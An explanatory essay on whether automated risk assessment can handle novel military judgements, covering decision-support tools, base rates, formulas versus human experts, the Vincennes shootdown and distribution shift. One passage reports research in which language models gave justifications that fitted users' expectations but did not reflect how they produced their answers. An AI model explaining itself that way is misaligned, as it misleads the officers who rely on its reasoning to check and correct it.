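# Can automated risk assessment handle novel, context-dependent judgements in military decisions?

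## What is automated risk assessment, and what makes a military judgement novel or context-dependent?

Automated risk assessment uses software to turn data into an estimate of a threat, a harm or the consequences of an action, for a person or another system to act on. Armed forces use it to estimate whether an attack is under way, what an object on a screen is, how many civilians a strike would kill and how an adversary would respond to a move. Software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes is usually called a decision-support system. Such systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts that the early ones used intricate decision trees, to which their builders gradually added knowledge of the field. Later developers trained the software to learn patterns from large volumes of data.

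The builders of both old and new systems work from past cases or ones they can imagine, but other situations arise in war. How far a commander can trust an estimate then depends a good deal on the kind of estimate.

In a hypothetical case, forty trucks leave an adversary's base at two in the morning and head towards the border. An observer on the other side has satellite images and some intercepted radio traffic. The convoy may be the start of an attack, a night exercise, an evacuation, or a response to an alert that the observer's own forces declared the previous afternoon.

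### Five kinds of assessment

The most urgent question about the convoy is whether an attack has begun. Warning systems take in indicators such as vehicle movements and radio traffic and return an alarm or a probability. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of mostly American decision-support products, lists early warning of war preparations among the uses that officials and companies had proposed. Identification is a narrower task, such as determining whether the vehicles are missile launchers, fuel tankers or buses. Image-recognition software assigns each vehicle to a category, and similar software picks out people.

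If the observer considers bombing the convoy, someone has to estimate the harm to civilians. US forces do this with a written procedure, the collateral damage estimation methodology, which grades each planned strike according to the weapon's effects and the people and buildings nearby.

The observer may also want to know how the adversary would respond if the observer moved its own aircraft forward. Stone (2021), in *U.S. builds new software tool to predict actions*, described a tool that American commanders in the Pacific had built for such questions. It calculates "strategic friction" between the United States and China from events since early 2020 and lets officials look up to four months ahead at planned arms sales, naval passages through the Taiwan Strait and congressional visits to Taiwan.

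Lastly, an officer can give all the reports to a language model, a program that learns from text and answers in ordinary sentences, and have it compare courses of action, such as waiting, sending a drone, raising the alert or striking. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites as one of the clearest examples of this use Thunderforge, a US Defense Department project to bring AI agents into military workflows.

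These estimates rest on very unequal evidence. Physical laws determine where a ballistic missile will land, and engineers can test their models against real flights. Intentions can only be inferred from words and acts. Probasco and colleagues put the number of past cases of uprisings at hundreds at most, and they cite a literature review which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics had ever been adequately validated. A forecast of what a particular general will do next week has no evidence comparable to the thousands of pictures available for labelling a truck.

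### Rules, classifiers and language models

A fixed rule is a calculation that people wrote down beforehand. The collateral damage instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) is a good specimen. It has five levels, each with a finer analysis than the one before. The analyst computes a hazard area around the aim point from tables of weapon effects and checks whether any homes, schools or other protected objects lie inside it. If none do, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops there. At the fifth level the analyst estimates casualties, and the grade is "high" if the number exceeds the limit in the operation's rules of engagement. Staff can work through all this with or without an automated tool. (The military has revised the procedure since: a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites an edition of July 2024.)

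The 2015 text explicitly excludes passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, secondary explosions, and weapons that malfunction. For a strike on the convoy, the estimate would therefore cover people asleep in the houses along the road but not a family driving behind the last truck.

Anyone can trace how such a rule produced its result, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) credits rule-based systems with high interpretability and reliability for that reason. But many skills are hard to write down as rules. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) note in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that by the 1980s rules from human experts had failed to handle the complexity of many real settings. Their example is recognising a human face, which people do easily but would struggle to explain.

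A trained classifier avoids this problem. Developers collect examples, say 50,000 overhead pictures of vehicles, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new picture, the classifier returns a score for each category, perhaps 0.8 for launcher and 0.2 for tanker. The developers choose the categories in advance, so in the usual design the classifier still divides its score among those categories when a picture shows a type of vehicle nobody labelled.

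A language model is trained on a far larger body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then trained further to follow instructions. It generates a reply piece by piece. It produces the words "attack unlikely" in the same way as the rest of the reply, without necessarily calculating a probability separately. Unlike a fixed rule or a classifier, it can take in a written briefing and raise a possibility that is not on any list of categories. However, its explanations are less trustworthy than their fluency suggests. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models gave justifications that fitted users' expectations but did not reflect how the models had produced their answers.

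### Probability, loss and judgement

Risk combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Agrawal and colleagues give the formal version. A decision maker chooses an action *x* while the true state of the world, *θ*, remains uncertain. A signal *s*, such as a classifier's output, yields a probability for each possible state. Every pairing of an action with a state has a payoff. If one writes losses, *L*, in place of payoffs, and takes a short list of possible states, the risk of an action is

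R(x) = Σ P(θ | s) × L(x, θ)

where the sum runs over the states, and the best action is the one with the smallest R.

The probability depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases assessed. Suppose that 10 of the last 1,000 night convoys opened an attack, a base rate of 1%. A warning system flags 90% of the convoys that open an attack and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 attack convoys and 99 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged convoy is opening an attack is 9 in 108, or about 8%. Now suppose that one night convoy in five opens an attack during a crisis. With the same error rates, the system flags 180 attack convoys and 80 harmless ones per thousand, and the chance rises to 69%, even though the picture of the trucks may be identical in both cases.

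A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the convoys to which it gives an 8% chance of attack, about 8% turn out to be attacks. Probasco and colleagues prefer wording that shows this record, so they would have a display say that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators rather than that there is a 90% chance of an uprising. For rare events the record is short, and it may be impossible to complete, because a bombed convoy leaves much the same wreckage whether it was on exercise or about to attack. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that if a state strikes first because of a machine's reading of troop movements, almost nothing could later prove the reading wrong.

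The losses depend partly on people's valuations. Suppose the observer can leave its aircraft on their airfield or disperse them. Its staff assign a loss of 100 to having the aircraft destroyed on the ground and a loss of 5 to dispersing them, whatever the convoy turns out to be. With an 8% chance of attack, staying put carries a risk of about 8, so dispersal is the better choice. But if the commander raises the loss from dispersal to 20, because the adversary may take it as preparation for a first strike, the aircraft should stay. Dispersal makes sense once the probability of attack exceeds the loss from dispersal divided by the loss it would avert, which is 5% on the staff's figures and 20% on the commander's. Part of the commander's figure is a forecast of the adversary's reaction, which better data could improve. The figure also depends on how bad a wider war would be compared with the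 loss of some aircraft, which is a valuation that people have to make.

Prediction means using data to fill in missing facts, while judgement means deciding which question to ask, which outcomes matter and how much. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent. Besides the odds of fraud, the bank needs to know the costs of refusing an honest customer's payment and of accepting a fraudulent one. They assume in their model that only people can supply those values, which is open to dispute.

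Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, apply the distinction to military affairs, where judgement takes the form of objectives and rules of engagement. People can sometimes exercise it in advance. In the US procedure, for example, somebody sets the casualty limit once and analysts apply it to strike after strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that specifying judgement in advance may fail in more idiosyncratic situations, where people must decide what matters for each new prediction. They expect automation to do best where data are plentiful and goals well defined, as in logistics, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgement is hard. They worry most about combining clear goals with sparse data, because a machine given a definite goal but poor information may fire on the wrong people.

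### Three kinds of novelty

The convoy may be new to the software because the *inputs are unfamiliar*. The trucks may carry a new type of camouflage, or snow may cover the road when the classifier was trained on desert images. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Fixed rules have the same problem. The US collateral damage tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but according to the 2015 instruction, a weapon's effects can reach significantly further on flat open ground.

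A judgement can also be novel because familiar inputs have taken on a new meaning. For example, night convoys from a base may have been exercises for ten years, but since yesterday's alert the same trucks leave in the same formation because their commander fears an air raid. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for any difference between the conditions in which developers built or tested a model and those in which people use it. They call it concept shift when the same observation comes to mean something else. Comparing an image of tonight's convoy with the training images would not reveal a concept shift, because the convoy looks the same as before.

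A judgement can also be novel because it involves a *question or option that nobody listed*. Software that sorts convoys into attacks and exercises has no category for an evacuation, but it will still return a score. Perhaps there has been an accident at the base, and the sensible response is to offer help over a hotline, which is not among the listed options. Opponents create this kind of novelty deliberately. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a savvy adversary to change the problem once software becomes good at solving it. Müller and colleagues consider the difficulty greatest in decisions to go to war, which typically involve a new enemy and have few historical precedents, some of them unsuitable. They add that the users of a system for such decisions often do not know beforehand what they want from it beyond good advice.

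### Context dependence and escalation

A judgement is context-dependent when it relies on facts outside the system's inputs, which can happen even in familiar situations. Under the 2015 US instruction, for example, a school that the enemy uses to store weapons loses its protected status and becomes a lawful target. Armies have met this case many times, but the roof looks the same from above whether or not there are weapons inside. A building's use can also change in an afternoon, while the instruction generally allows imagery up to 90 days old, or up to 180 with a waiver when intelligence shows no sign of change in the area.

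Engineers can turn some missing facts into inputs. The alert that sent the trucks onto the road is recorded in the observer's own operations log, which a warning system could in principle read. The intentions of the adversary's commander are harder to supply, not least because he may not have decided what to do. Probasco and colleagues compare this kind of uncertainty to tossing a fair coin, where someone can know the exact odds without knowing how the next toss will land. Other missing facts are moral. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants whom soldiers may lawfully attack, yet miss features of the situation that raise doubts about whether they should. Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of the "naked soldier", an enemy who is found unarmed and, say,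 bathing.

In the convoy's case, a missing fact could do more damage than a single wrong answer because it could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens or intensifies through acts that nobody meant to have that effect. Suppose the observer raises its alert and the adversary responds by moving its trucks out of harm's way. A warning system that takes in only the adversary's movements would show a higher probability of attack, which could lead the observer to raise its alert again. The Pacific tool does include American actions in its data. A US official told Stone that demand for the tool came from the wish not to upset China inadvertently, but Stone reported no test of whether its forecasts came true.

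### The human alternative

People misread convoys too. The duty officer at two in the morning is tired, has perhaps ten minutes, and may have no more information about yesterday's alert than the software has. Neither will be perfect, so a commander needs to know whether the software does better or worse than the people who would otherwise make the estimate under the same time pressure. Similarly, the US instruction requires only those precautions in attack that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time.

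The US Air Force ran roughly this kind of comparison, called DASH-3, in Las Vegas in September 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain and AI tools from six companies received the same briefing, about 20 pages long. They then drew up courses of action for problems that included some well outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy vessel adrift at sea. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were valid.

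The gap is large, though some of it comes from the set-up. It compares the best of several tools, at 97%, with the people as a group, at 48%. That tool's developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts of the briefing so that the software could process them. Most of the participants knew only air operations, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Accuracy was closer in an earlier round, DASH-2. The tools produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the machine plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* described the software's accuracy as on par with people's.

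Despite these reservations, DASH-3 counts against the common assumption that humans handle unfamiliar problems better than machines. It is weaker evidence about changed meanings and unlisted questions, because the organisers set the task and the briefing supplied the relevant figures on missiles and jammers. A fair test on the convoy would have to give the duty officer her ten minutes and her telephone, since she could learn about the alert with one call to the operations room.

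## Do formulas or experienced people judge risk better?

One telephone call would give the duty officer a fact that the warning software lacks, but her estimate may still be worse because she has to decide how much the fact matters. Psychologists have compared people with formulas since the 1950s, mostly in forecasts about patients, prisoners and students. They call it clinical prediction when a person weighs the information in their head, and statistical prediction when a formula combines it the same way every time. Many of these formulas were simple enough to work out by hand, so the research concerns the simplest kind of automated risk assessment.

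### The record since 1954

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the first 20 or so comparisons between formulas and clinicians in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

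In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the nearly 100 such studies done by then and concluded that the formula had equalled or beaten the people in virtually every one. Grove and Meehl came to much the same conclusion about 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

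Grove and colleagues' full meta-analysis (2000), which statistically pooled those studies, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and people did clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two performed about equally well. Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and people did relatively worse when their information included an interview. A meta-analysis by Aegisdottir (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for the formulas in the most stringent group.

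The advantage is therefore real but modest. In routine work a draw also favours the formula, since it costs less and takes no time.

### Why simple formulas win

People often reach different conclusions when they judge the same case twice. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to sort patients into psychotic and neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, including the mistaken ones, and tested both the clinicians and the formulas on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. Such a formula adds no knowledge to the clinician's, but it applies the clinician's own policy consistently.

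Researchers express this with the lens model equation. Let *r* be the correlation between a person's estimates and the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Then

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best formula. Rₛ is how closely a formula can reproduce the person's estimates, and G is how closely the person's weighting of the information matches the best weighting. C is positive if the person knows something useful that the formula leaves out.

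Suppose Rₑ is 0.6 for a warning task, and the duty officer has a G of 0.9 and an Rₛ of 0.8. If she has no useful extra knowledge, C is zero and her accuracy is 0.43. A formula that copied her weighting would reach 0.54, and the best formula would reach 0.6. She would need a C of 0.35 just to match the best formula.

People also tend to choose poor weights. Meehl thought that clinicians went wrong partly because they neglected base rates. In the convoy example, that would mean treating an alarm in a quiet year like an alarm in a crisis. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, adds that people often struggle to work out how even two or three variables interact, and that more data does not necessarily help. Formulas that just add the variables together almost always do at least as well as clinicians who believe they are integrating a lot of information.

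People are better at finding information than at combining it, according to reviews summarised by Kuncel (2013). In the convoy's case, this suggests that the officer should make her phone call and then enter what she learns into the software, if it has a field for it.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

A formula often has no field for a rare, decisive fact that a person can see. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. It may give a probability of 90%, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore that figure. Too few professors break a leg on the day of a film for the formula to include the possibility. Such a fact is called a broken-leg case, and yesterday's alert is one in the convoy example. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer's warning of American missiles in 1983, is the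 best-known person to have overruled a military system and been right.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. A broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because there is hardly any doubt about the fact or its effect on the evening, whereas both are in doubt when someone has the impression that a convoy "looks wrong".

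An officer who overrides a formula can be better than chance at spotting its errors and still make the results worse. Suppose a formula classifies 1,000 convoys as attacks or exercises and gets 850 right, and an officer reverses 100 of its answers. The number of correct answers rises only if more than 50 of those 100 were among the formula's 150 errors. If she picked the 100 at random, about 15 would be errors. If she did twice as well, she would correct 30 errors but create 70 new ones, and the number of correct answers would fall to 810. This calculation treats missing an attack and mistaking an exercise for an attack as equally bad. If missing an attack would be far worse, she can prepare for one without disputing the formula's estimate.

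### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The best test of Meehl's warning comes from a bail court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, an algorithm scored the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where the algorithm recommended detention.

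It is hard to tell whether they were right to, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. To address this, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so that all the judges faced a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how all defendants below a given risk score would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that with releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. This meant that a judge would not count as less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

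By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their departures from it raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, with a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed a hearing or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that this figure would have been 14.7% if the court had released everybody.

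The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain it. Among judges with enough cases in both halves of their caseload, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper, but they made better use of information outside the formula. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the specific warnings that court staff had written on the file. These judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant, out on bail, was arrested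 for a serious violent crime.

So some files did contain exceptional facts that justified overriding the algorithm, but most judges looked to the wrong facts. A court would have had trouble identifying the good judges in advance. Years of experience, a law degree and previous work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, perhaps because police work rewards quick decisions, though that estimate is also imprecise. Public scrutiny did not help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed the algorithm's advice to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

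Research in other fields also mostly favours formulas and guidelines over individual judgement. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) in which the managers who most often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse recruits. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most doctors' departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know when the guidelines do not apply.

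Armed forces could learn from the bail study's method as well as its result. If rank and years of service predict skill at overruling software as poorly as experience did in the bail court, a headquarters can identify who does it well only by recording each override and its outcome. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, whereas an officer on a warning desk may never see a real attack in a whole career.

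### When experience deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition. One of his early duties in the Israeli army in the 1950s was to assess candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident in the next one.

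Gary Klein studied experts who got things right, including commanders of fire crews. The commanders rarely compared options. They used more than a decade of experience with real and simulated fires to recognise a situation, thought of one plausible action, ran through it mentally and carried it out if it seemed to work. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could also detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

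The two men agreed that two conditions separate the fire commander from the army interviewer. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is right. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise emerges only when conditions like these two are met.

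Some military tasks meet both conditions. An artillery observer sees within a minute where a shell has landed and can correct the next shot. Identifying vehicles in images can also meet them if somebody regularly checks the answers on the ground. Estimating civilian harm is less likely to meet them because, although blast follows physical laws, the analyst seldom visits the site afterwards and may never learn who was in the building.

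Warning of an attack mostly fails the second condition. An officer who has watched night convoys for ten years without an attack has learned a good deal about exercises but nothing directly about attacks. Forecasts of an adversary's reaction are worse, because feedback may take months and nobody finds out what the adversary would have done if the observer had left its aircraft where they were. Kahneman and Klein still allow for skill in war, which they class with poker because good moves improve the odds even though the player cannot know the next card. But a general may see only one or two wars, which gives far less chance to learn than the thousands of hands a poker player sees.

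Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts shows how poorly experts can predict events when they lack regular cues and feedback. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked 284 specialists, over about two decades, to estimate the probability of tens of thousands of outcomes, such as whether a government would fall or a war would spread. On average they did little better than if they had given every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists in a region did no better than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything by one big theory.

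The trend rules are less useful to a warning officer than one would expect from their scores. A rule that projects last year forward will be right about most countries in most years, but it will miss the outbreak of nearly every war. Armies keep warning desks for those few cases, and an average over a long list of forecasts is a poor measure of how well a rule predicts them.

Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament funded by the American government, and some participants did consistently well. Angelova and colleagues cite Mellers and colleagues (2015), who found that the tournament's best forecasters were better than typical ones at telling signals from noise. Most questions had a definite answer within a year or so, and participants saw their scores, so they got some of the feedback that ordinary political life does not provide. The results support using training and scoring to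 improve forecasts over a few months, but they offer much less reassurance about urgent decisions made in the middle of the night.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 to Dubai and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines, and flown towards the ship.

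Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 for the US military and had access to the ship's data tapes. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that his findings contradicted much of what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account from the Iran Chamber Society, describes the conflict over the aircraft's identification code.

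| | First reports | Investigation and data tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | A civilian code throughout |

The Vincennes carried Aegis, one of the most advanced combat systems in the navy, and its sensors had measured the flight correctly. The mistake came from the people reading the displays. Fogarty's report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), traces it largely to an operator's announcement of the military code. The operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where it picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. After the announcement, members of the crew expected an F-14,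 and at least one of them reported that the plane was descending while his screen showed it climbing. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of the evidence to fit what people already expected.

The circumstances made it easier to misjudge the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, described 3 minutes and 45 seconds in which one team in the command centre worked frantically to sink the gunboats while the aircraft approached. The airliner did not answer repeated radio challenges. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, another American warship in the Gulf. That attack may have affected how the crew read an ambiguous blip, much as another defendant's crime can affect a bail judge, although the attack was much more relevant to the crew's decision.

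According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe later said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was *not* coming to join the fight. The captain was therefore looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless, which is a choice about how to weigh the two possible errors. Suppose only lives counted, and holding fire against a real attacker would lead to 37 deaths while firing on an airliner would lead to 290. Firing would then make sense only if the chance of an attack exceeded 290 in 327, or about 89%. A captain may well value his own crew more highly, and this one feared for the whole ship. But by this calculation, doubt alone would not have justified firing without the false reports that made an attack seem close to certain.

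A checklist that added up the recorded height, code and route would have favoured an airliner. Formulas avoid the kind of inconsistency and selective weighting that the crew showed. But the case doesn't fit the research perfectly, because the crew made mistakes in collecting the information as well as in combining it. Software that took the operator's false military code as an input could have made the same mistake.

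The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, showed that people could get this judgement right. They tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, though unlike the Vincennes crew, they were not fighting gunboats. Kahneman and Klein note that the disaster led the US Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress.

### From repeated tasks to rare crises

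When a task recurs often and its outcomes are recorded, the evidence favours letting a tested formula make the estimate. People should depart from the formula only for specific facts they can name and check, and their superiors should track how often those departures prove right. Vehicle identification and forecasts of equipment failure could work this way.

For rare crises no comparable evidence exists, and it would be very hard to gather. To show reliably that one method is right 90% of the time and another 80%, a researcher needs about 200 cases for each. No state has 400 nuclear alerts or surprise attacks to study, and those on record differ so much that pooling them would make little sense. People remember famous cases such as Petrov, who was right to distrust a machine, and the Vincennes crew, who would have done better to trust theirs, because the stakes were so high. Such cases are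 therefore a poor sample of how often people or machines err.

A general preference for human intuition in a crisis is no better supported. Intuition and formulas are trustworthy under similar conditions, since both depend on regular patterns and a record of past outcomes. In a new situation, the officer's judgement and the software's output may both be guesses. But the officer has two advantages that the studies rarely measure. She can ask a question that nobody put to the software, and she can notice when one fact changes the meaning of all the others.

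Studies of settled conditions cannot show whether those advantages outweigh inconsistency and fear, because they usually test a formula on cases similar to those it was built on. Officials in the bail judges' city had tested their algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the city stopped interviewing defendants in person and suspended the algorithm, and the researchers' data end there.

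## Why do models that pass their tests fail when conditions change?

Tests on defendants from ordinary years could not show how accurate the bail algorithm would be during a lockdown. Warning and recognition software has the same problem, because a test score is an average over the cases the testers used.

Let *x* now stand for the input that the software receives, such as a radar image or a set of indicators. Let *y* stand for the truth it has to estimate, such as the type of vehicle or whether an attack is coming, and p(x, y) for how often each combination occurs under the test conditions. If *f* is the model and *L* the loss from its answer, the average loss under those conditions is

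R = Σ p(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

Testers estimate R by running the model on a random sample and averaging the losses. If a model gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong, its true error rate under the same conditions is probably within 1.4 percentage points of 5%. A larger sample narrows the margin. But in the field, combinations of x and y occur with different frequencies, q(x, y), and testers cannot learn how far q differs from p by drawing more cases from p.

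### Three kinds of shift

The joint frequency splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common an input is, and p(y | x) is the chance of an outcome, such as an attack, given that input. The base rate of attacks is p(y), and p(x | y) describes what attacks look like. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

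| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | The convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift (covariate shift) | p(x) | p(y given x) | Snow covers the road |
| Base-rate shift (label shift) | p(y) | p(x given y) | Attacks become more common but look the same |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | Sometimes p(x), p(y) or both | Convoys that used to mean exercises now mean fear of an air raid |

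An input shift does not change the right answer for each picture. For example, the correct label for a launcher in the snow is still "launcher", whether or not the model recognises it.

As the convoy calculation showed, a base-rate shift changes the chance of an attack given the same picture, but anyone who knows the new base rate can calculate the change. No such calculation exists for concept shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) describes as hard to adapt to because the relationship between *x* and *y* has changed in an unknown way.

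### An alarm that is right 99% or 0.9% of the time

Suppose an alarm goes off in 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless cases. Real attacks are scarce, so the testers try it on 5,000 simulated attacks and 5,000 harmless cases. It goes off in 4,750 of the attacks and 50 of the harmless cases, so about 99% of its alarms are correct.

In the field, perhaps one case in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million cases, the alarm catches 95 of the 100 attacks and also goes off for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. Only about 0.9% of its alarms are now for real attacks, although the software has not changed. Its overall accuracy has risen from 97% to 99%, because almost all the cases are harmless ones that it correctly ignores.

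At this base rate, half of the system's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than about one harmless case in 10,500, roughly a hundredth of its present false-alarm rate. Testers would need to run it on hundreds of thousands of harmless cases to verify a rate that low.

Correcting for a new base rate is simple. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm multiplies the prior odds of an attack by 95, which is the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% misfire rate. Even odds become 95 to 1, while odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 105. *Shift Happens* describes the same adjustment for classifiers in general. But the staff need to know the new base rate, and in a crisis they may only be able to guess it.

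The correction also assumes that the 95% and 1% rates still hold, but they can change too. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports tests of detectors of machine-written text on a different collection from the one they were trained on. Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The detectors' performance fell much more when measured by the share of machine-written texts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate than when measured by AUROC. A warning desk needs a low false-alarm rate, so AUROC could overstate how well an alarm will work in new conditions.

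It can also be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. If a system suddenly flags twice as many convoys, attacks may have become more likely, or the adversary may have started a new type of exercise that resembles an attack. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish a base-rate shift from an input shift using data alone.

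### When a cue changes its meaning

Suppose an adversary keeps missile launchers in garrisons, and an observer has records of 1,000 tense nights. The adversary dispersed the launchers on 200 of those nights and attacked on 100, and most of the attacks followed a dispersal. Then the observer acquires bombers that can destroy the garrisons. The adversary begins to disperse its launchers whenever it fears a raid, and leaves them in place before its own attacks to preserve surprise.

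| | Attacks on nights with dispersal | Attacks on nights without dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Old record | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| After the change | 4 of 200 (2%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |

A model built on the old record still estimates a 40% chance of attack on nights when the launchers disperse and 2.5% on nights when they do not, but the correct figures are now 2% and 12%. Changing the assumed base rate cannot correct both estimates, because it multiplies the odds of attack by the same number every night and so cannot reverse their order. Cutting the odds to about a thirtieth would bring the estimate for dispersal down to 2%, but it would also push the estimate for nights without dispersal below 0.1%.

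Someone who only counted dispersals and attacks would also miss the change, because both periods have 200 dispersals and 100 attacks. They would discover it only by comparing forecasts with results, which means waiting for attacks. *Explanation Shift* (2022) constructs a similar case in which two variables swap their influence on an outcome while the overall distributions of inputs and outcomes stay the same.

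Some assessments are more prone than others to changes in p(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), these changes are common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. In image recognition, shifts in the inputs dominate because people label the same object consistently. Identifying a vehicle resembles image recognition, while warning of an attack from a list of indicators resembles prediction from tabular data.

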